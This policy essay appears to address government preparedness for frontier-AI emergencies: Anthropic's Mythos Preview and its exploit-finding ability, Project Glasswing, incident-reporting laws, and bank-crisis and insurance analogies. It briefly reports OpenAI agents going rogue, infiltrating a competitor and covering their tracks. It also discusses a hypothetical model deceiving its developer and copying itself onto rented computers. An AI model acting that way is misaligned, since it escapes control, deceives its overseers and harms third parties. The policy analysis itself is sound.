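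To study an unreleased AI model, an outsider needs either its weights or permission to send it questions, and only the developer can provide these, voluntarily or under a legal order. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) reports that developers use such models for weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months ahead. Developers have also become more secretive in general. Axios' *We've been warned* (2026) reports that Stanford University's index of how much AI developers disclose fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year.

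Outsiders may depend on the developer for evidence even when an incident affects another company. Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI described how its agents had gone rogue, infiltrated a competitor and covered their tracks.

### What Anthropic found in Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the best-documented case of a model with a dangerous ability that only its developer could see. According to SecurityWeek, the public first heard of the model less than two weeks earlier, from a Fortune report whose details Anthropic confirmed.

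In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe about a month of testing inside the company. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system, gave the model a one-paragraph request to find a security flaw, and left it to work. They gave each copy of the model a different file so that the copies would not all find the same flaw. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth pursuing.

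The model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Searching OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total.

An attacker who finds a flaw still has to write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic's previous best model had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, the company was most concerned that the model could also combine partial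 exploits into a complete attack.

Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do any of this. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so even a developer may not discover a dangerous ability unless it happens to test for one.

### How much outsiders could check

Outsiders could confirm little of this in April. More than 99 per cent of the flaws had no fix yet, so Anthropic withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic hashes of some of their findings. A hash is a short string calculated from a document, and changing even one letter of the document produces a different string. Once Anthropic publishes one of the documents, anybody can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company already had that exact document in April. But publication could take up to 135 days after Anthropic reported the flaw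 to the software's maintainers, and until then the hash doesn't show that the flaw is real.

People to whom Anthropic gave access could check more. Security contractors working for the company reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

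Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which draws on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, also found a major advance in writing exploits. These results make it hard to dismiss the developer's warnings about Mythos as marketing based on fear, as critics sometimes do with such warnings. They don't confirm that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws, and the British institute could not have run its tests without access to the model.

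### Project Glasswing

Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the staged release it chose instead, an early and large example of the approach. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. It also offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

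By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in sectors the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. In October it moved the members into a wider programme with three levels of access.

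The project gave defenders a head start they would not have had if Anthropic had simply put the model on sale. It also let a private company decide which hospitals and power grid operators could look for their own weaknesses first. Anthropic seems to have seen the problem, since it suggested that an independent body might be a better long-term home for such work.

Its estimate about rival companies also shows why governments can't just wait for independent confirmation. Only the developer has the evidence until someone else builds a similar model, and by then an attacker may have one too.

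### The meeting of 7 April

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest American banks to the Treasury so that they would know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and take precautions. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that they summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, as well as JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon, who could not attend. Three days later, Canada's central bank met the country's major lenders on the same subject.

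Accounts differ on who decided to hold the model back. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to delay the release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic presented the restriction as its own choice and mentioned only ongoing discussions with US officials.

None of the five banks that attended was among Glasswing's named launch partners, so their chief executives may have received a warning about a model that their own staff could not examine. They could still act on it. In *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to install software fixes faster, check their suppliers, limit access to their systems and improve detection, and noted that none of these measures was new. Being unable to verify a warning matters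 less when the right response is something companies should be doing anyway. It would have mattered much more if officials had asked the banks to shut down their payment systems for a week.

In *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, writes that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement, and that the bankers left without knowing what the warning obliged them to do. Private notes may exist, but neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve has released an account. If hackers later broke into one of the banks, shareholders could argue that its board had ignored a clear warning, investors could complain that the bank had not disclosed the risk, and the Federal Trade Commission could call its security unreasonable given what its chief executive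 knew. Neither side would have a record of what the officials had told the bank.

At a meeting in the same building in October 2008, by contrast, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson gave nine bank chiefs a one-page document to sign, committing their banks to accept government capital. The banks took $125 billion between them. The bankers knew exactly what they had agreed to, even if they disliked the terms.

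Shah proposes that financial regulators and the federal cybersecurity agency issue joint guidance with four parts:

- It would describe the conditions that justify such a meeting, such as a credible assessment that a model is far better than earlier ones at finding or exploiting flaws.
- It would specify who must attend, including the largest banks and major energy and healthcare organisations.
- Officials would send those who attended a written summary by a set deadline.
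- Each organisation would pass the summary to its board's risk committee and record how it responded.

Shah anticipates that officials may prefer not to write things down, because opponents in a lawsuit can demand the documents and a record limits what regulators can do later. He answers that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own versions, which regulators can't correct. His answer is persuasive, and the guidance would need no new law. But the summaries would be confidential, so the public would still have no record. The proposal would improve how a warning reaches the banks, but it gives nobody a right to test the model, so the evidence behind the warning would stay with the developer.

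### What developers must report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some reports from frontier developers. California's has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Reporting deadlines vary widely across these laws.

| Jurisdiction | Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report |
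|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering it | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | 72 hours | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| EU | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The European Commission's AI Office |

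California and New York shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For comparison, a 2021 federal rule gives American banks 36 hours to report a serious computer incident.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. The text of California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

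- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

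Only the last of these can happen without anyone being hurt or losing property. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same four.

So neither law counts it as an incident when a model becomes able to find thousands of flaws in the world's software. Theft of the model's weights does not count either, until somebody is injured or the thief causes a catastrophe. The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers expert-level help with biological and similar weapons, a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, and cyberattacks that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight". An attack in which a criminal closely directed Mythos might not meet that last condition, although Glasswing was meant to prevent this kind of misuse. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's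 definition as virtually identical.

In the imaginary case of the model that copies itself onto rented computers, the developer notices the escape at noon on Monday. If the model deceived its developer to get out, the escape might count as a reportable incident. New York's deadline would then be noon on Thursday, the day copies begin to reach computers abroad, and California's would be twelve days later. If the model escaped without deceiving anyone, the developer might have nothing to report until the copies did serious harm. A responsible company would call the government on Monday anyway, without being legally required to.

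The EU's voluntary code is stricter on this point. Developers who sign it promise to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious security breach, including a model copying out its own weights, within five days.

Officials can still learn about a dangerous ability in other ways when no incident has occurred. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to submit summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. In California and New York, these are due every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule. But Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for about a month before announcing it, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived too late. California and New York also require a developer to publish its risk assessments when it makes a new model available to others. Illinois will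 also have reports from outside auditors, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, even if no incident has occurred.

The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross its computing threshold. Officials can then learn early that a powerful model exists, but not what it can do. Developers who sign the code also send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting it on the European market, and the Commission can demand documents or evaluate the model itself. These checks might never apply to a model that stays inside the company.

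States could close much of this gap with a small change. California already requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities. It could also require them to tell the state within a day or two when an unreleased model crosses a threshold. Some developers might respond by setting the thresholds higher or testing less, so the state would need some power to check their thresholds and testing.

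### Power to stop a model without seeing it

The US government has shown that it can compel a developer to act. In June 2026, it issued an order that led Anthropic to disable two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. This time the government held back evidence. Officials described the suspected jailbreak to the company only verbally, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the method had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

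Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent process grounded in technical facts. A bank supervisor usually examines a bank before restricting it, and can show the bank's managers what it found. Export controls let officials restrict a model without examining it or showing the developer their findings. If Anthropic and the government had been required to share their evidence with an independent tester, they might have settled within a day or two whether the jailbreak justified switching off the models.

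### Was 2008 any less opaque?

Private information was also a problem in the 2008 crisis. Investors could not tell which firms held the bad mortgages, and some firms deliberately hid their condition. Lehman Brothers used an accounting device to move about $50 billion of assets off its books at the end of a quarter, which made it look less indebted. Staff from the Federal Reserve and the securities regulator had been working inside the firm since March 2008. The public learned of the device only in 2010, from an examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court.

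The objection is largely right. Access is not enough, because officials inside a company can miss what matters if they don't know what to ask for. The risk would be even greater at a frontier developer, where few officials have the expertise to judge the tests.

Financial information is harder to keep inside one firm than information about an unreleased AI model. Every loan has a lender and a borrower, so someone outside Lehman had a record of each of its debts. Those lenders could refuse to renew their loans, and the publicly quoted price of insuring Lehman's debt rose. Developing an AI model creates no matching record outside the developer. Investors may hear rumours about an unreleased model, but no contract or price shows them what it can do.

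AI should be easier to inspect than a bank in one respect. A developer can give an official tester access to the same model that its own staff use, and the tester can repeat the staff's experiments within days, whereas two honest accountants can disagree for months about what a mortgage security is worth. The British institute's work on Mythos shows that this kind of testing is practical. The obstacle is that testers need permission, which a law can provide.

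The difference from 2008 is therefore one of degree, but it is large enough to change what governments should do. The most relevant lesson comes from the reforms of 2010, when Congress let a council of regulators put large nonbank financial firms under Federal Reserve supervision and created a research office that could demand data from financial companies. Legislators could give a public body similar powers over frontier developers, including a right to test models before release, but that body would also need staff who knew what to test.

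### How companies are planning for the day after

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through how the public and politicians would react to a catastrophic AI event. The executives think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company runs exercises on a range of scenarios but does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

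Much of this planning is political. The companies expect Democrats to try to shut down AI quickly after a disaster, and are mainly trying to educate members of Congress. Executives believe regulation can't pass now, but they want to shape the laws that leaders would turn to after a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise advise governments to have drafts ready before a crisis. If only the companies have drafts, frightened legislators may adopt those.

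One Democratic aide told Axios that Washington can put party differences aside in a real crisis, as it did in 2008 and during COVID-19. In 2008 that took a very public shock. The House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue on 29 September, share prices plunged the same day, and the House passed a revised version four days later. A blackout caused by AI would be just as visible, but legislators would also need to know whether a criminal had misused a public model or an unreleased one had escaped, and much of the evidence might be on a developer's computers.

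Lehman's examiner could reconstruct the bank's collapse because its records survived and a court had authorized him to see them. An AI developer can delete logs or alter a model within minutes, perhaps for a good reason such as stopping an attack. Governments could require developers to preserve the relevant logs and an exact, secure copy of the model after a serious incident, and could decide in advance which investigators may examine them.

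## Why there is no lender of last resort for AI

An official who had seen all of a developer's test results would still need a way to respond. In 2008 the main tool was money. A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends to sound institutions when nobody else will. It is the best-known example of a backstop, which is a standing promise of enough resources or protection to stop a crisis from reinforcing itself. Nobody has an equivalent for AI, and for most AI emergencies it is hard to see how anyone could build one.

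### Bagehot's rule

In 1866 Overend and Gurney, the largest of the London firms that traded short-term commercial debt, got into trouble with risky long-term loans. The Bank of England refused to rescue it, and a panic followed. Danielsson (2026), in the London School of Economics lecture slides *Bailouts*, credits the episode with helping to establish the doctrine of the lender of last resort. In 1873 Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, published the advice that central bankers still quote, which is that in a panic a central bank should lend freely to solvent banks, against good collateral and at a penalty rate. Judge (2019), in *Guarantor of Last Resort*, notes that historians cannot find that exact formula in Bagehot's book. The penalty rate discourages banks from borrowing if they can get money elsewhere, and the collateral protects the central bank if it has misjudged the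 borrower.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90 million and holds loans that will pay back $100 million if it keeps them. Frightened depositors withdraw $50 million. Buyers who know the bank is desperate pay only 70 cents on the dollar, so the bank has to sell about $71 million of loans to raise the cash.

| $ million | Before the run | After selling loans | With a central bank loan instead |
|---|---|---|---|
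| Loans the bank holds | 100 | 29 | 100 |
| Owed to depositors | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Owed to the central bank | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The bank's own capital | 10 | −11 | 10 |

The bank's borrowers are as likely to repay as they were before the run. The whole loss of $21 million comes from selling assets in a hurry. Withdrawals of about $23 million would wipe out the bank's capital, so a depositor who expects larger withdrawals has good reason to withdraw first. If depositors believe that the central bank will lend, that reason disappears, and the central bank may never have to lend.

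The result is different if the loans are bad and will pay back only $80 million. The central bank lends $50 million and takes $50 million of loans as collateral, which leaves $30 million for the remaining depositors, who are owed $40 million. Depositors who understand this will run faster. Judge, citing the economists Charles Calomiris and Urooj Khan, also says that a secured loan to a weak bank can start a run.

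### Dangers that fear did not create

Most AI emergencies are more like a bank with bad loans than a sound bank facing a run, because restoring confidence does not fix the underlying problem. An exploit for hospital software works whether or not the hospital is worried about it. If a thief copies a model's weights and the government pays a billion dollars to get them back, the thief can hand over one copy and keep another.

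As Danielsson notes, a central bank also creates the balances that banks are short of, so it cannot run out of them. No other rescuer can do this. A central bank can supply the money depositors want, but no agency can issue a hospital the patient records it has lost. The closest thing to a central bank's reserves would be people and equipment ready to deal with the AI system itself. According to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, there is no such "pre-positioned technical capacity to diagnose and contain AI-related harms".

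### The improvised guarantees of 2008

Some of the backstops used in 2008 were improvised, so perhaps governments could improvise one for AI. Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, describes how officials did it. Emergency loans had eased the strain for a year without ending the crisis, partly because creditors had real doubts about what the banks owned. A guarantee works whatever the reason for a run, because a creditor with a government promise doesn't need to know anything about the bank. It would stop the run even on the bank with $80 million of good loans, though somebody would eventually have to cover the missing $10 million.

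The Federal Reserve had no legal power to guarantee anyone's debts. It got much the same effect by lending banks the full price of certain short-term debts they bought from money market funds that needed to sell, with no claim on the banks if the debts went bad. Within ten days it had lent more than $150 billion. The Treasury backed its own guarantee of the funds with money that Congress had set aside in 1934 to manage the value of the dollar. The rescue of the insurer AIG began as an $85 billion commitment and grew to more than $184 billion. Congress later narrowed these powers, including by barring the Federal Reserve from rescuing individual firms.

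Officials improvised legal authority, but they already had access to money, because the Federal Reserve could create dollars and the Treasury could borrow them. Improvising authority seems possible for AI too, since the US government stretched export controls in June 2026 to act against two of Anthropic's models. But legal authority to act against an escaped model does not give the government a way to stop it. Chatham House similarly concluded that crises accelerate the use of existing institutional mechanisms "but rarely create them from scratch".

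Powers stretched to fit an emergency are also clumsy. The June order restricted users by nationality because export controls work that way. Judge would rather give the Treasury Secretary an explicit, limited power to issue emergency guarantees. Every guarantee would expire within two years of the power's first use. The Secretary would have to report to Congress within a year on what had gone wrong, and would need its approval to protect the same class of creditors again. The guarantee would allow time to find the underlying problem, which in 2009 took measures such as the bank stress tests.

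That design would suit an emergency power over AI models better than the guarantee itself. A law could let a named official suspend a model for, say, 14 days. The official would have to send legislators a written explanation within that time, and a second suspension on the same grounds would need the agreement of a court or the legislature. Two years would be far too long, because a developer might release several new models in that time.

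### Computing power for defenders

Emergency computing power might substitute for emergency cash. Anthropic offered Project Glasswing's members enough free use of Mythos Preview for about 5,000 searches like the one the model ran on the OpenBSD operating system. A government could keep a similar reserve and open it to hospitals and power companies as soon as a dangerous new model appeared.

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) suggests that if AI investment collapses, Congress could turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud. The proposal is not about emergencies, but the cloud's operator could agree in advance to give defenders part of its capacity in an emergency, much as airlines agree to lend the military aircraft in a war.

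Unlike the other substitutes, extra computing power for defenders can prevent harm rather than pay for it, but only when defenders are held back by how fast they can find flaws. Mythos Preview had already found far more flaws than anyone had fixed, and more computing power would have lengthened the list faster than people could write and install patches. It would help even less against a model that had already escaped. Computing power is also scarce, unlike central bank money. A government that had not reserved any would have to take it from other customers during the emergency, and some of those customers might be defenders too.

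### Authority to suspend a model

In March 1933, as depositors across the United States rushed to withdraw their money, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for a week while officials decided which were sound enough to reopen. Suspending an AI model could also provide time to respond, and it would reduce the danger directly, because anyone using the model for crime through its developer's service would immediately lose access.

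Suspending a model is most useful early, while the developer still has the only copy. It has no effect on stolen weights, on a model that anyone can download, or on an exploit that a criminal has already saved.

Suspending an AI model also does some harm. According to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), the three largest outside providers supplied 44 per cent of the third-party AI models that British financial institutions used in 2024, up from 18 per cent two years earlier. If officials switched off one provider overnight, banks that relied on it to detect fraud might have to stop some payments, and defenders would lose the model too. A good suspension law would therefore let officials cut off some users but not others, and banks would need to rehearse working without their usual model.

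### State-backed insurance

Insurance is the substitute with the most detailed proposals behind it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) bases its proposal on the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents in the United States in three layers. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, and the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion. The law caps the industry's liability there and leaves the rest to the government, with Congress deciding how to cover it. A $20 billion accident would leave the government with about $6.5 billion. The scheme gave private insurers the confidence to enter the market, and so far it has earned the government a little money.

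A payment after the event compensates victims and may keep a hospital or a power company in business, but it doesn't stop an attack. Insurance can prevent harm only indirectly, by making carelessness expensive beforehand. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government scheme, centred on this incentive, that every AI developer would have to join.

The reason for making it compulsory is that a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. A developer worth $500 billion might release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm would be $100 billion, but the developer's own expected loss would be $5 billion, because it could lose at most $500 billion. A safety measure that halved the risk would be worth $50 billion to society and $2.5 billion to the developer. If the developer had to pay a fee equal to the expected harm,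 halving the risk would save it the full $50 billion.

The calculation then depends on the 1 per cent figure. Insurers price house fires using data from millions of past fires, but AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* identifies the lack of historical data as the main difficulty in insuring AI. Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own, and reward them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that favours answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. This gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly, but those beliefs may still be wrong.

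*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes a more hopeful view of private insurers. It argues that an insurer forced by law to carry a large share of the catastrophic risk from a few developers would have to invest in modelling and reducing that risk, because waiting to learn from claims would cost too much. That seems plausible for cyberattacks, where an insurer could demand better security, but it is less plausible for a disaster that would bankrupt the insurer too.

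Investors could carry some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return but lose their value if a predefined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers sponsor such bonds for AI. Trading the bonds would give outsiders a price to watch, but investors would know little about an unreleased model, so a stable price might only mean that they hadn't been told about a danger.

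### Runs at machine speed

Central banks would still be useful if AI caused a financial panic. On 9 March 2023, depositors, many of them coordinating online, withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. People made those decisions themselves. According to Danielsson's slides on AI, the departments that manage banks' cash are already among the biggest users of AI in banking, so software may decide whether to withdraw money in the next shock.

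*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to analyze how AI would affect a financial crisis. After a shock, each institution chooses whether to run or stay. If most stay, the shock passes and those that stayed do well, but if most run, the first to sell get the best prices and the last may fail. AI systems process information faster than people and often learn from the same data, so they are more likely to make the same choice at the same moment. This calms the market if they all stay, but if they run, a crisis that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

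In the earlier example, the bank could survive withdrawals of about $23 million. If $50 million leaves at a steady rate over an hour, withdrawals pass that limit after 28 minutes. A central bank whose committee needs three hours to approve a loan would be too late, and software that predicted the delay would have more reason to withdraw money. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore favour lending facilities that the central bank commits to in advance and that start automatically.

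Automatic lending might also help banks that put off asking for loans because asking makes them look weak, since they would no longer have to ask. But a machine cannot pause to consider whether the borrower is solvent, as Bagehot's rule requires. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, has proposed that banks deposit assets with the central bank beforehand, like customers of a pawnbroker, and borrow against them in a crisis. This would help because the central bank could value the collateral in advance and then lend in seconds. Banks' AI systems would presumably search for assets that the central bank had overvalued, so the central bank would have to keep checking its valuations.

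Even a central bank's loan might not reach the banks that needed it if attackers had disabled the payment systems. Danielsson also warns that in the middle of a crisis people read a missing payment as a sign that the bank is bust. The central bank could lend without limit, but engineers would still need to repair the systems before people trusted that the banks were sound.

### A collapse in AI investment

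The other financial danger is that investors stop believing in AI. They came closer to doing so in November 2026, when Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, was without its chief executive, Jensen Huang, for eleven days and its shares lost about a trillion dollars in value. The shares rose 31 per cent on the day he returned. *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported how much of the earlier loss remained after the rally, and *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades* (Bomey, 2026) reported that AI shares were falling again two days later.

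Lenders were more nervous than shareholders. The Chinese finance portal JRJ reported that the annual cost of insuring $10 million of debt issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, had risen above $1.2 million. Nvidia had guaranteed some of such companies' purchases of its chips, and credit investors worried that Huang's return meant more guarantees.

Whether a collapse would need a central bank to step in depends on who has lent the money. Danielsson argues that losses on shares fall mostly on the investors themselves, and that even bad debts stay contained if bondholders, insurers and pension funds hold them. The danger to the whole system comes from banks holding AI debts that supervisors can't see. Ramzanali is more worried, because AI, cloud and chip companies own parts of one another, and much "private" credit is the public's pension and insurance money. Ramzanali cites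 an estimate that a fall like that of internet shares after 2000 could destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth.

The mortgage losses of 2008 support Danielsson's main point that it matters who holds the debt. But AIG was an insurer, and the government felt it had to rescue the company. AI debts could therefore do harm even if insurers hold them.

In either case, a central bank could lend to sound banks caught in the panic, but it could not make an unprofitable data centre profitable. If AI companies had borrowed more than their customers' payments could ever cover, they would be like the bank with bad loans, and taxpayers would have to fund any rescue.

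### Rescuing a company and containing a model

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for financing AI infrastructure, then withdrew the remark after a backlash, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CFO floats federal 'backstop' for AI infrastructure, sparking immediate controversy* (2025). If she meant loan guarantees, she was suggesting the kind of help that Danielsson ranks best for the firms that receive it and worst for taxpayers, who take on a risk that is hard to price and get no share of any recovery.

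Critics on both the left and the right oppose a rescue. The Revolving Door Project, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), asks Democrats to rule one out under any circumstances, and Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare to resist demands for one. Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, makes a conservative case against a rescue and recalls the anger over 2008. Vighi (2026), in *AI’s First Bailout*, thinks a rescue has already happened, because Nvidia's board cited advice from senior levels of the US government when it reinstated Huang. Calling this a rescue stretches the word, since the government did not lend, guarantee or buy anything.

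Judge argues that governments cannot credibly promise never to rescue anyone, because once a panic starts the harm spreads far beyond the firms that caused it. Ramzanali also opposes a bailout but allows for the possibility, and says that any help should bring the public something in return, such as shares in the companies.

None of this would make a dangerous model safer, because a developer's finances don't determine whether its model is dangerous. A highly profitable developer can have a model that is copying itself onto other people's computers.

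The two problems could still occur together. A bankrupt developer might lose the staff who guard its model weights, and its creditors might want to sell the weights to the highest bidder. The government could protect the weights without rescuing the shareholders. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the FDIC took it over and protected every depositor, but the shareholders lost their investment. An equivalent for AI would keep the security team paid and the weights secure while a court divided the rest of the company.

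The size of the AI companies could also make officials slower to act against a dangerous model. If suspending it might start a stock market crash, a treasury minister would have a strong reason to delay by asking for another test. This is a reason to give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the markets, and to warn the central bank before the order is issued.

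## Why there is no vaccine for AI, and how far patches serve

During the pandemic, governments spent heavily to keep people and companies solvent, but making people immune took a vaccine. In many AI emergencies, the nearest equivalent would be a software patch, a change to a program that closes a security flaw. Both are countermeasures, which remove or reduce a specific threat. But a vaccine can also protect people who haven't had it, while a patch often protects only the computer it is installed on.

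### Herd immunity

Epidemiologists use R for the number of people each case infects in a population with no immunity. Suppose R is 3 and a perfect vaccine has made two thirds of the population immune. Two of the three people whom a patient would have infected now stay well, so each case infects only one other on average. With any more immunity the outbreak shrinks. In general, if a share p of the population is immune, each case infects R × (1 − p) others, and this falls below 1 when

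p > 1 − 1/R

The unvaccinated third could still catch the virus, but it rarely reaches them because most chains of infection end at someone immune, an effect called herd immunity.

The formula assumes that people mix at random and that the vaccine always works. If the vaccine blocks only 80 per cent of infections, 83 per cent of people need it. If it blocks 60 per cent, the outbreak can grow even when everyone is vaccinated. COVID-19 was closer to the second case. Later variants spread faster than the original virus, and the vaccines prevented deaths much better than they prevented infections, so the virus kept circulating in countries where nearly every adult had received a dose. Most of the benefit probably went to the people who were vaccinated, and a patch can provide the same kind of protection.

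### A million servers

If a million servers run the same faulty program and the owners of 99 per cent of them install the patch, 10,000 servers remain vulnerable.

A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, may do little harm to the 10,000 careless owners who haven't patched their servers, provided the other 99 per cent have. Suppose it picks its targets at random, and each infected server attacks 50 others before somebody cleans it. Without the patch, R, the average number of servers that each infected server infects, would be 50. With 99 per cent of servers patched, R is 0.5, so an outbreak that starts on one server reaches about two in total and dies out. The careless owners benefit from everybody else's patches, much as unvaccinated people benefit from their neighbours' vaccinations. If the worm were faster and each infected server attacked 1,000 others, the threshold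 for containing it would rise to 99.9 per cent.

A directed attacker can search for unpatched servers, whereas a virus spreads without any means of identifying unvaccinated people. Many servers reveal their software version to anyone who connects. An attacker who checks 1,000 servers a second gets through the whole million in about 17 minutes and then has a list of the 10,000 worth attacking. The 990,000 patched servers are safe, but they do nothing to protect the rest.

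### WannaCry

Victims of the WannaCry worm had two months to protect themselves before the attack. Microsoft published the patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack code that the NSA had developed, and the criminals behind WannaCry used it in the worm they released on 12 May.

The worm disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, according to Britain's National Audit Office, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Its central IT body had told trusts in March and April to install the patch. Hospitals often have reasons to delay, because restarting a scanner takes it out of use and an update can stop specialised equipment from working. Some computers ran Windows XP, which was so old that Microsoft had stopped issuing public patches for it. Microsoft released one for this flaw only after the attack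 had begun.

Many companies still hadn't installed the patch six weeks later, when another piece of malicious software, NotPetya, used the same flaw. NotPetya also stole passwords from each computer it infected and used them to log in to patched computers on the same network. One unpatched machine could therefore expose a whole company, which is roughly the opposite of herd immunity. The White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion.

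### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, attackers began targeting PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, before the patch was ready. On 21 October, PHP's maintainers fixed two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

*The PHP Foundation's Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security (2026)* explains why one flaw took so long to fix. A developer noticed the first signs of it in 2024, but nobody then knew how to exploit it. Every proposed fix had a serious drawback. One would have broken existing programs, another might have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and a third required changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix.

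On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault, and Calif's report showed that an attacker could use it to take over a server. *Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz, using AI models, found one of the flaws on 19 August and had working attacks on two popular website systems within two days. The fix came about ten weeks after the first reports, although it was by then the foundation's top security priority. AI had made the flaw much easier to find, but people still had to choose a fix that wouldn't break websites.

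The flaws' official identifiers began circulating online on 20 October, nearly a day before the release. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's security team, which had already recorded an attempted attack on 17 October against one of its honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. On the day of the release, the team found exploit code that was 12 hours older than the patch.

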